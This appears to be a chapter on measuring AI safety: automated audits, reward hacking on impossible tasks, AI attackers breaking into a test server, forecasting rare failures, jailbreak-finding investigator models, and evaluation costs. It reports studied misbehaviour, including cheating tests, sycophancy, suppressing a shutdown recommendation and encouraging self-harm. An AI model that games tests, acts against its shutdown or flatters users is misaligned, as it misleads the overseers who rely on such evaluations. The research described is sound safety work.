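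The abstract describes ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. An auditor that reads this learns to give the target a task it cannot complete honestly, which probably explains most of the effect. Transcripts helped less with sycophancy, perhaps because that benchmark's quiz questions, followed by "Are you sure?", offered few ideas for getting a reviewer to approve faulty code.

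The scores of 1.7 and 6.1 therefore come from tests of different difficulty. An auditor without the abstract could have reported that Grok almost never cheats, when a better scenario would have shown that it often does. Neither score estimates how often Grok cheats in real use.

The increase in scores from the transcripts also disappeared in a different scenario. Slater and colleagues took five reward-hacking seeds from Kissane and colleagues and ran each one four times for every pair and resource. Perhaps these seeds already gave the auditor enough ideas, but nobody has tested this.

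A library of real code, also borrowed from Kissane and colleagues, did lower the scores in three of the four pairs. Kissane and colleagues had found no significant change in reward hacking. The scale may explain part of the disagreement. Kissane and colleagues had judges answer a yes-or-no question, and if a score falls from 4 to 2, a judge may answer "no" both times. When Slater and colleagues scored their own audits with a yes-or-no question, the drop was no longer significant.

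The reason a codebase lowers the scores is unclear. The target may cheat less in a realistic project, so the lower score would be closer to its behavior in real use. Or the codebase may limit the auditor to a scenario with few chances to cheat, which would make the audit worse at finding failures. In the two pairs where the codebase lowered the reward-hacking scores most, the judges' realism ratings rose (from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5), which fits both explanations.

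### Why auditor and target count as a pair

An audit score depends on the auditor as well as the target, because the two write the conversation together. Both targets seemed to have a moderate problem with reward hacking when Grok audited them with no resource, but neither seemed to have one when GPT-5.6 was the auditor.

Even the ranking of the targets can depend on the set-up. When GPT-5.6 audited for sycophancy without a resource, DeepSeek looked worse than Grok, scoring 5.7 to Grok's 3.4. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0. The intervals around the last two scores overlap, so Grok may not be worse there, but DeepSeek is no longer clearly worse.

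Averaging over the auditor-target pairs would hide differences in how a resource affects the results. The codebase's odds ratio for sycophancy was 0.28 when GPT-5.6 audited DeepSeek and 3.58 when it audited Grok. These effects nearly cancel (0.28 × 3.58 ≈ 1), and the combined estimate for all four pairs was 0.85, close to the 1 that would mean no effect. Slater and colleagues therefore gave each pair its own baseline and tested whether a resource's effect differed between pairs. It did for all three behaviors, though the evidence was weakest for harmful compliance. With 20 rollouts per combination and many comparisons, any single pair's result could still be due to chance.

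Grok was also the only model to audit itself, and that pair had the highest reward-hacking score, 9.1 with transcripts. A model may be especially good at finding its own weaknesses, but one pair is not enough to tell.

### Missing audits and disagreeing judges

The table has no harmful-compliance scores for GPT-5.6 as the auditor because OpenAI's safeguards flagged its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them. This happened when GPT-5.6 had no resource or had transcripts, but not when it had the codebase. Slater and colleagues suggest that having a ready-made codebase let GPT-5.6 skip the reasoning that had triggered the safeguards. They lost 80 of their 720 planned rollouts and excluded another 40 from the analysis because there was nothing to compare them with. The result for harmful compliance therefore depends on a single auditor.

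These gaps are visible, but if the safeguards had blocked only the most aggressive audits, the remaining ones would have made the target look safer. A failed audit can also be scored as if the target had behaved well. In one sycophancy rollout, Grok wrote its commands as ordinary text, so no audit took place, and the rollout got the lowest score. Leaving it out would raise that combination's average from 7.4 to about 7.7.

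The judges can refuse too. Slater and colleagues first chose Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it declined to score so many transcripts that they replaced it with the panel of three.

Krippendorff's alpha measures the panel's agreement by comparing the judges' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected if their scores were unrelated to the transcripts. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The panel's alpha was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy. An alpha of 0.63 means that the judges' disagreement was 37% of the amount expected by chance, not that they gave the same score 63% of the time.

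MiniMax caused much of the disagreement. GLM's and Kimi's scores correlated at about 0.9 with each other, but at only 0.60 to 0.73 with MiniMax's. Since the same panel scored every condition, this disagreement makes the averages noisier but can't easily explain a jump from 1.7 to 6.1. The judges could still share a bias, and no humans scored the transcripts as a check.

### The same result by different routes

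An attacker can repeatedly reach the same result by different paths. A path is the sequence of attack stages the attacker goes through. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack a deliberately insecure server 100 times each. A run was a full success if the model broke into all three of the server's services.

| Attacker | Full successes in 100 runs | Distinct paths in 100 runs |
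|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 |

GPT-4o-mini's 56 full successes took 56 different paths, so a defender who watched for one known sequence would miss nearly all of them. These paths were not 56 kinds of failure, because every full success involved the same three services and, with an average of 24 steps per run, two paths could differ by a single repeated stage. Some of the consistency came from the test software, which told models to move on when they got stuck.

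Claude's count of 61 successes needs correcting because Anthropic's servers were overloaded during the test and rejected 91 of Claude's 1,135 requests, which cut 39 runs short. The test software recorded these errors as refusals, so an early draft reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. Erdem read the full logs and found no refusals by Claude. All 58 runs without an overload error were full successes, so by the 3/*n* rule, Claude's failure rate on a working connection was probably below about 5%.

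The overload also made the result depend on when the runs took place. Claude broke into one of the services in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50. A tester who stopped halfway would have reported a much higher rate for the same model and server.

### Four kinds of repeatability

A claim that a result "repeats" can mean four things, and a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, can undermine each in a different way.

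| What the tester does | What stays the same | If a hosted model changes or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Replays a saved trajectory | The whole interaction | The record survives, but an AI judge may need a substitute |
| Reruns the same set-up | The seed, settings and models | A rerun becomes impossible, or mixes chance with the change |
| Changes the auditor or judge | The seed and the target | A new auditor needs the old target, while a new judge needs only the records |
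| Rebuilds the test independently | The claim under test | A rebuild can use other models, but a different result is hard to explain |

The evidence for *replaying* is the strongest. Erdem could correct the false refusals only because the logs still existed. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, a judge scored the same saved trajectories three times, and the success rates for two models had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. Complete reruns gave 1.21 and 0.70. The judge alone may therefore account for much of the variation between runs, though three repeats give only a rough estimate.

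The same saved records can still lead to different conclusions. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt. Two reasonable ways of combining the same saved results gave different figures for four of the models.

Rerunning an evaluation usually produces different trajectories but a similar average score, as it did with Bloom. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 60,000 trajectories from six agent systems and reports that single-run scores for the same system varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports a less stable case, in which the lowest of 23 runs on the same 95 tasks scored 57.9% and the highest scored 76.8%, but the judge also wrote new grading criteria for each run.

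A large number of audits can make a result look more repeatable than it is. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 Petri audits on each of several versions of GPT-4.1, using 100 seeds for each of 15 types of failure. Scores for the same type tended to be similar, and allowing for this made the uncertainty intervals 2.6 to 3.3 times wider, so the 1,500 audits were worth only about 140 to 220 independent ones. With these wider intervals, none of the retrained versions differed clearly from the original.

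The evidence gives little support for changing the auditor. In Slater and colleagues' experiment, replacing Grok with GPT-5.6 removed most of the apparent reward hacking. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a similar drop in a test of AI models that look for faulty code. The original auditor caught 33 of 110 faults, and its stronger replacement caught 4. The stronger model flagged less of everything under the study's rule for what counts as serious, so it wasn't necessarily worse at finding faults.

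Published Petri scores come from very different set-ups. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, while Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for both and allowed up to 30 turns per audit, half as many as Slater and colleagues. The turn limit matters because one way of filtering the training data seemed to help slightly in Chen and colleagues' 30-turn audits but not in their 10-turn ones.

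Rebuilding an incident independently can confirm that a failure is reachable, but it is weaker evidence of how common the failure is. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) used public information to recreate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. They saw the same kinds of misbehavior, but the rates depended on details they had to guess, and safeguards kept one model out of half the tests.

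### When the model is gone

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes *version drift*, in which a provider changes how it runs a model, from *product drift*, in which it replaces or removes the model. Both can happen while the name stays the same. Facchini tested four models for bias in investment decisions in September 2025 and tried to repeat the test a year later. Providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth still favored founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four fifths as large as in the first test.

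Models can become unavailable in much less than a year, as four of Sarkar's eight did within ten weeks of the measurements. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and it acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies.

Several of these tests can no longer run in their original form on Anthropic's service. In August 2026 the company retired Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote, ran and judged Bloom's original benchmark, and on November 30 it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two auditors for Petri 2.0. Erdem had planned to repeat Claude's 100 attacks because a mistake had left Claude at a temperature of 1.0 while the other models ran at 0.3. But Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June, and the newest version of its interface no longer accepts a temperature setting.

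A model's replacement under the same name is easier to miss than its retirement, because requests to a retired model return an error. Since December 1, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A tester who reran an old script without reading the notice could mistake the difference between the two models for random variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Erdem used, is still available. Of Erdem's four models, Qwen2.5-Coder is the safest for a later rerun because it ran on a local computer, and no provider can change or withdraw a saved copy.

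## Forecasting how often a found failure would occur in use

A developer or regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how often ordinary users would encounter a failure. A search's success rate doesn't show this. If the office agent deletes mail in 100 of 1,000 searched runs, the rate in real use could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 million.

### Weighting each failure

Importance sampling, which corrected the failure rate in the earlier example of the huge inbox, works whenever the tester knows two probabilities for each failure. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of trajectory *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) its probability under the search. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the trajectory is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure rate in use is the total probability of all failing trajectories:

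*P* = Σ *p*(*x*) · *h*(*x*)

Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

*P* = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *h*(*x*)

The second sum is the average of [*p*/*q*] · *h* over the trajectories that the search produces. The tester can therefore estimate *P* by adding up *p*/*q* for every failure found and dividing by the number of runs. If each of the 100 failures was 2,000 times more likely under the search than in use, each has a weight (*p*/*q*) of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing that by 1,000 runs gives an estimate of 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

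This estimate is correct on average only if the search could have produced every failure that occurs in use. If the search always gives the agent a huge inbox, failures with small inboxes are left out of the sum, however common they are.

A few large weights can also dominate the estimate. Suppose 99 of the 100 failures each have a weight of 1/2,000, but the last one began with an everyday request and was as likely in use as under the search, so its weight is 1. The weights then sum to about 1.05, and the estimate is about 1 in 950, which is 21 times as high as it would be if all 100 had a weight of 1/2,000. A tester who missed that one failure would report about 1 in 20,000 and see no sign of a problem.

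For conversations, the main obstacle is that *p* is unknown. A language model playing the user can assign a probability to any message, but this is the probability that the model would write it, which may differ from the probability that a real user would. The errors also multiply across turns. If the simulated probabilities are twice as high as they should be at each of ten turns, the weight of the whole conversation is about 1,000 times too high.

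### Rare answers to a known request

Testers don't need to model users if they fix the request and estimate how often the target answers it badly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made an unsafe version of each target by shifting its internal activity away from refusal. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Both probabilities are known exactly. The estimates roughly matched those from sampling 10,000 answers per request from the original model, while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The comparison left out requests for which none of those 10,000 answers was harmful, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures.

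The failure rate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

Angell and colleagues also give a formula for conversations, which multiplies the target's weights over all its turns. The same simulated user writes the other side throughout, so the user's probabilities cancel out. The formula estimates the failure rate with simulated users, so its accuracy for real users depends on how closely the simulation resembles them. Angell and colleagues haven't tested the formula.

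The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied the opposite case, in which inputs vary at random and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares methods for estimating how often an input from a precisely defined distribution makes a tiny model output one particular token. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling did best, but it needs to find at least one input that makes the model output the token.

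When it can't, ARC instead records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from it. One version splits each recording into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. It estimates the token's probability as the share of combinations that would produce the token, which can be wrong if the two parts are not independent.

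Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. ARC's comparison had adjusted such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the failure in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance and are easy to sample. This method usually had the smaller error when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. ARC's recombination method tends to overestimate, so it did better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty, as they might in a test for catastrophic failures. So far, this work has covered only single tokens from models with at most four layers.

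### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate failures that a test was too small to show. They start with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behavior. Two queries may both have produced only refusals, but the forecast still distinguishes between them if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a billion.

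As the number of queries grows, so does the highest elicitation probability among them. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many samples tends toward one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for a transformed score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

In the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. The score of the worst query therefore rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Here is a made-up example in which the tester has 1,000 queries:

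| Number of queries | Score ψ of the worst one | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.30 | 0.005% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −1.61 | 0.7% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −0.92 | 8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.22 | 29% | Forecast |

The choice of the Gumbel shape rests partly on an analogy. A language model's prediction error falls as a power law with more training, and drawing more queries while keeping the worst resembles training for longer. Many but not all of the tails in Jones and colleagues' data followed the expected line.

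They tested the forecasts mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast three quantities for much larger sets: the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once. For comparison, they fitted a simpler curve (a log-normal) to all the scores.

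| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel tail | Average error, simpler curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| At least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

The errors behind the average in the first row vary widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was still less than 2 percentage points. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

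Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because a model can calculate that without generating answers. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases in that test, the method correctly predicted when the worst query would work more than half the time.

The forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but nobody has checked a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion, which is a million times as many. The researchers also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't show what happens when users change their behavior or attackers adapt.

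### From queries to trajectories

To apply this method to an agent, a tester could treat each starting situation (a user, a task and an inbox) as the query. The query's elicitation probability would be the chance that a rollout from that situation ends in failure. The forecast would depend on several assumptions.

For a forecast, the situations would have to be independent draws from real use or something close to it. An auditor that writes each scenario after seeing how the last one went doesn't sample this way. The simulated user would also have to respond as real users do, since later turns affect whether a rollout fails.

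The tester would also need to measure small probabilities for whole rollouts. An agent can delete an inbox in many different ways, so no single sentence can represent the failure. Measuring a 1-in-1,000 chance by counting failures takes thousands of rollouts per situation, although the tester could stop early on situations that clearly won't be among the ten worst.

The hardest condition to meet is that the worst situations in the test resemble the worst ones in use. Summer Yue's agent failed after its software condensed a long history and dropped her instruction. If none of the test inboxes were large enough to trigger this, the ten highest scores would come from other kinds of failure, and a line through them could not be used to predict how often a failure like hers would occur.

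### A lower bound that guides the search

Importance sampling can also help find failures. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains *investigator* models to write prompts that bring out a described behavior. If the behavior appears once in 100,000 answers, almost every prompt gets a reward of zero and the investigator learns nothing. To solve this, Transluce uses the *propensity bound* (PRBO), a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers show the behavior.

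It uses a second model, the *proposal* model, to write answers that do show the behavior. A bound of this kind follows from the weighting formula, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

ln *P* ≥ average of [ln *s*(*y*) + ln *p*(*y*) − ln *q*(*y*)]

*P* is now the expected score of the target's answer to one prompt. The judge gives answer *y* a score *s*(*y*), which is above 0 and at most 1. The target gives this answer with probability *p*(*y*), and the proposal model gives it with probability *q*(*y*). The average is taken over the proposal model's answers.

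If a proposal model always writes the same bad answer, with a score of 1, and the target would give that answer once in 10,000 tries, the bound is ln(1/10,000), or about −9.2. A better prompt that raises the chance to 1 in 1,000 raises the bound to −6.9. Ten ordinary answers to each prompt would probably all look fine, but the bound shows the investigator which prompt is better. But the bound may be far too low. If the target had 50 other equally likely bad answers, the true rate would be 51 times as high and the bound wouldn't change.

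3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab, reports that investigators trained this way worked on open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. A later comparison, *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), found that the bound worked well when an investigator learned many behaviors together but had limited success with single behaviors chosen to be hard.

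The bound applies to the prompts that the investigator writes. Sarah Schwettmann, one of Transluce's founders, says in a talk (Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*) that these techniques don't show how likely such situations are in the real world. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), the lab's later catalog of more than 1,300 odd or harmful patterns in six open models, doesn't show this either. For each pattern, the researchers sampled many answers to estimate how often the model responds that way, from 1% of the time to nearly always. One model answered a question about grout cleaner with a sexual proposition. The question described the user as on hands and knees and "getting so dirty", and it's unknown how often people ask about grout in those words.

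### Which features change the rate

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how parts of a situation raise or lower the rate of bad behavior, instead of estimating the rate itself. They built 11 test environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a recommendation to shut the assistant down. They varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

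Six factors were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing a goal, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goal and those of the humans. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions about how independently to act. A logistic regression then gave each factor an effect on the odds:

ln(odds of bad behavior) = *b* + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>12</sub>

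Here *b* is a baseline for each model and environment, and each *c* depends on the setting of one factor. An effect of 2:1 doubles the odds, which raises a rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 33% to 50%.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to act against human wishes, and telling it how independently to act. When goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they made the bad action more likely in 92% of cases. Whether the bad action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't calculating consequences. Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behavior.

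Some of the "bad" behavior may have been harmless. Goal conflict had a very large effect on the newest Claude models in an environment where the user wanted an urgent email sent. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models had often asked for clarification before sending the email.

The first versions of the environments typically produced no bad behavior, so the researchers changed them until some appeared. Selecting scenarios this way can make an effect appear where none exists. Say a tester tries 20 versions of a scenario that threatens the model with replacement, with 20 runs each, and the true failure rate is 5% in every version, with or without the threat. There is about a 79% chance that at least one version will show three or more failures, a rate of 15% or higher. If the tester picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably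 fall toward 5%, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference.

To guard against this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each change on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models. They kept changes that raised the average rate across combinations, so they weren't selecting for scenarios in which, for example, a threat happened to coincide with many failures. This helps keep the comparison between factors fair, but it doesn't make the environments typical of real use, and some models noticed they were being tested.

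If the effects carry over, they could still help with forecasting. A developer who knows that a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 real sessions could predict that a change that doubles its odds will raise the rate to about 1 in 5,000.

### Searching for kinds of query

The exact prompt that a search finds may never occur again, but a category of similar prompts can make up a measurable share of real traffic. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore search for categories, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. One model writes category descriptions, and another writes realistic queries for each category. Both models learned from public collections of real queries. A third model scores how badly the target's answers violate a principle, such as not being sexist, and a filter lowers the scores of queries that explicitly ask for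 bad behavior. Each category's score combines the scores of its queries.

One search method uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the categories. The other keeps a pool of the worst individual queries, uses a language model to identify what they have in common, and tests variations on the resulting category. Across seven models and 12 principles, both found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries, and the second was usually faster. For example, one target model was much more likely to predict AI rule over humanity when the question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for an ordered list.

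To calculate how often a category of queries causes failures, multiply the share of real queries that belong to it by the share of those that get a bad answer. If 1 in 5,000 queries belongs to the category and 10% of those get a bad answer, the category causes a failure in 1 of 50,000 queries. A company can estimate the first share by classifying a sample of its logs, which is far easier than estimating the probability of an exact message. The result is a minimum for the overall failure rate, since other categories may add more failures. Each extra condition in a category's description makes the category rarer, so a high-scoring category may match very few real queries.

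### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a similar model already in use doesn't need the weights if it starts from that model's real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took random ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders measured the share of bad replies, which was the forecast. After release, the same graders measured the actual rate.

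Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehavior, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Grading mistakes that affected both the forecasts and the measured rates would not show up in this comparison.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been differences between the replay and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Such differences could cause larger errors for agents, which depend on tools much more than chatbots do.

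Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model worked almost as well as the replay. The replay was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and its average score on the test chosen in advance was no better. It was more useful when rates had changed, with the smaller error for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

Outside testers can try the same method with public chat collections, which gave weaker but still informative forecasts. Neither version finds very rare failures, because replaying real conversations is ordinary sampling. Williams and colleagues put their detection threshold for a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003%, the rate the 3/*n* rule gives for 100,000 replies without that misbehavior.

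## EarlyEval and the cost of long evaluations

Testing 100,000 chatbot replies is affordable because each one takes one model call. An audit of an agent can last 60 turns, with both an auditor and a target running at every turn, so cost limits the number and length of rollouts.

### Where the money goes

The number of rollouts for each target is seeds times auditors times repeats, so 100 seeds, two auditors and five repeats require 1,000 rollouts. The cost of each rollout depends mainly on how many turns and branches it has.

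Most of the tokens in a long rollout come from rereading. A language model has no memory between calls, so the software sends it the whole conversation again at every turn. As an illustration, suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 120,000 on the sixtieth. Over *n* turns, the total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000 · *n*(*n* + 1)

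Sixty turns therefore need 3.66 million input tokens, while six turns need 42,000, so ten times as many turns take 87 times as many tokens. If the auditor branches from turn 30 and reruns the rest, the target processes 2.73 million tokens, only about a quarter less than in a full rerun, because later turns have longer inputs.

Many providers reduce this cost by *caching*, storing the processed history and charging less to reuse it. The last column below assumes stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

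| Illustrative rollout | Input tokens | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 6 turns | 42,000 | 15,000 |
| 60 turns | 3,660,000 | 474,000 |
| Turns 31 to 60 again, after branching | 2,730,000 | 327,000 |

Caching makes the 60-turn rollout 87% cheaper, and branching then saves 31% of the cost of a full rerun. If the provider has deleted the cached history, the model has to reprocess 60,000 tokens at full price when the branch starts, and the saving drops to about 20%.

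Rereading can dominate real sessions even more than it does this example. In the Claude coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analyzes, the model on average reread 194,361 tokens, received 8,479 new ones and wrote 690 at each step. Rereading accounted for most of the cost.

The auditor also has a history, which in Petri includes the abandoned branches. After going back from turn 60 to turn 30, the auditor in the example would read another 4.53 million tokens over the next 30 turns. The target would read 2.73 million, bringing the total to 7.26 million, almost as many as the 7.32 million for a new audit. The auditor benefits from knowing what has already failed, but branching saves almost no tokens unless the software condenses the auditor's history.

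Judging is usually cheap by comparison, since the judge reads the transcript once. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* lists the turn limit and compaction as Petri's two main cost controls. In a small experiment described in the LessWrong post *a cheap specialist judge gets used by agents but fails to*, the model running the audit accounted for an estimated 97 to 99% of the cost, so a cheaper judge could save very little.

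Grading costs more when the work is hard to judge. In PaperBench, where agents try to replicate research papers, one attempt cost about $400 in model fees, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Grading the attempt cost $66 with a small model and would have cost about $830 with a larger one. Each attempt also needed a GPU for 12 hours.

People's time is harder to reduce. Reading the worst 5% of 1,000 transcripts takes reviewers 12.5 hours at 15 minutes each. Some testers say in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they get far less time with new models than they used to.

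### What recent evaluations cost

In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected costs from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that runs different models with the same agent software. Each figure is the cost of one attempt at every task, as of June 2026.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | $64 | $300 | $674 | 54 |
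| GAIA | $297 | $122 | $1,305 | 165 |
| SWT-bench | $810 | $460 | $735 | 500 |
| SWE-bench Verified | $935 | $760 | $715 | 500 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 | 517 |

Gemini was the most expensive model on SWT-bench and SWE-bench Verified but the cheapest on Commit0 and SWE-bench Multimodal. The cost of an evaluation therefore depends on both the model's price per token and how long it works on each task.

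For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, an average of $1.84 each. They skipped one combination of model and benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. On the same benchmark, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The two agents used different models and different software, so it isn't clear which caused the difference in cost.

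Most of that money paid for a single attempt at each task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the total for eight attempts at about $320,000. According to the leaderboard's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, the team has paused adding new models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a hacking task, whereas BOA's most token-intensive searches averaged 92,900 tokens per task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At $10 each, five runs on each of 71 such tasks would cost $3,550 per model. Time can be a tighter limit than money. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites an AISI run that used 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and took around ten hours.

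### Predicting how a run will end

EarlyEval saves money by stopping a run once its outcome seems clear. In one coding task, for example, an agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing. The method works as follows:

1. Collect old runs on the same benchmark, with their outcomes. Shi and colleagues used more than 21,000 runs from three benchmarks.
2. Cut each run off at every step, and label each partial run with the final outcome.
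3. Train two predictors on the partial runs, one for success and one for failure. They use the agent's behavior (such as edits, errors and repeated actions), the text of the task and tool results, and the overlap with a correct solution if the benchmark provides one.
4. After each step of a new run, calculate both probabilities. If either reaches a set threshold, stop and record the predicted outcome. Otherwise, let the agent continue.

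The predictors are collections of decision trees that run in less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor. A language model could make the same predictions, but calling it at every step would use up some of the savings.

To imitate the arrival of a new agent, Shi and colleagues left one agent out of the training data at a time and tested the predictors on it. An agent here is a model together with its *scaffold*, the software that gives it instructions and tools. On TerminalBench, they also ran one test that removed from the training data every run with the left-out agent's model, and another that removed every run with its scaffold.

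| Test | Threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new model | 0.90 | 25.4% | 42.7% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 0.85 | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 points |

The token savings are larger than the step savings because EarlyEval skips the final steps, when the history is longest. The agents' ranking stayed nearly the same, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

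The errors are small partly because Shi and colleagues chose, for each test, the lowest threshold that kept the average error within about two points. A tester who had to choose a threshold in advance might get larger errors. The predictors were also trained on other agents' attempts at the same tasks, so they could learn which tasks agents usually fail.

Predictions of success were much less reliable than predictions of failure. With a new scaffold on TerminalBench, 31% of the runs that EarlyEval stopped as successes would have failed. On Toolathlon, the success predictor never reached the threshold, so all the savings came from predicted failures.

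### Stopping a safety test early

Shi and colleagues tested whether agents complete tasks, not whether they behave safely. A two-point error matters little when an agent succeeds half the time, but it could completely hide a rare safety failure. If the office agent deletes mail without permission in 1% of runs, a predictor that labeled every run safe after one step would miss every failure, yet it would be right 99% of the time and underestimate the failure rate by only one point.

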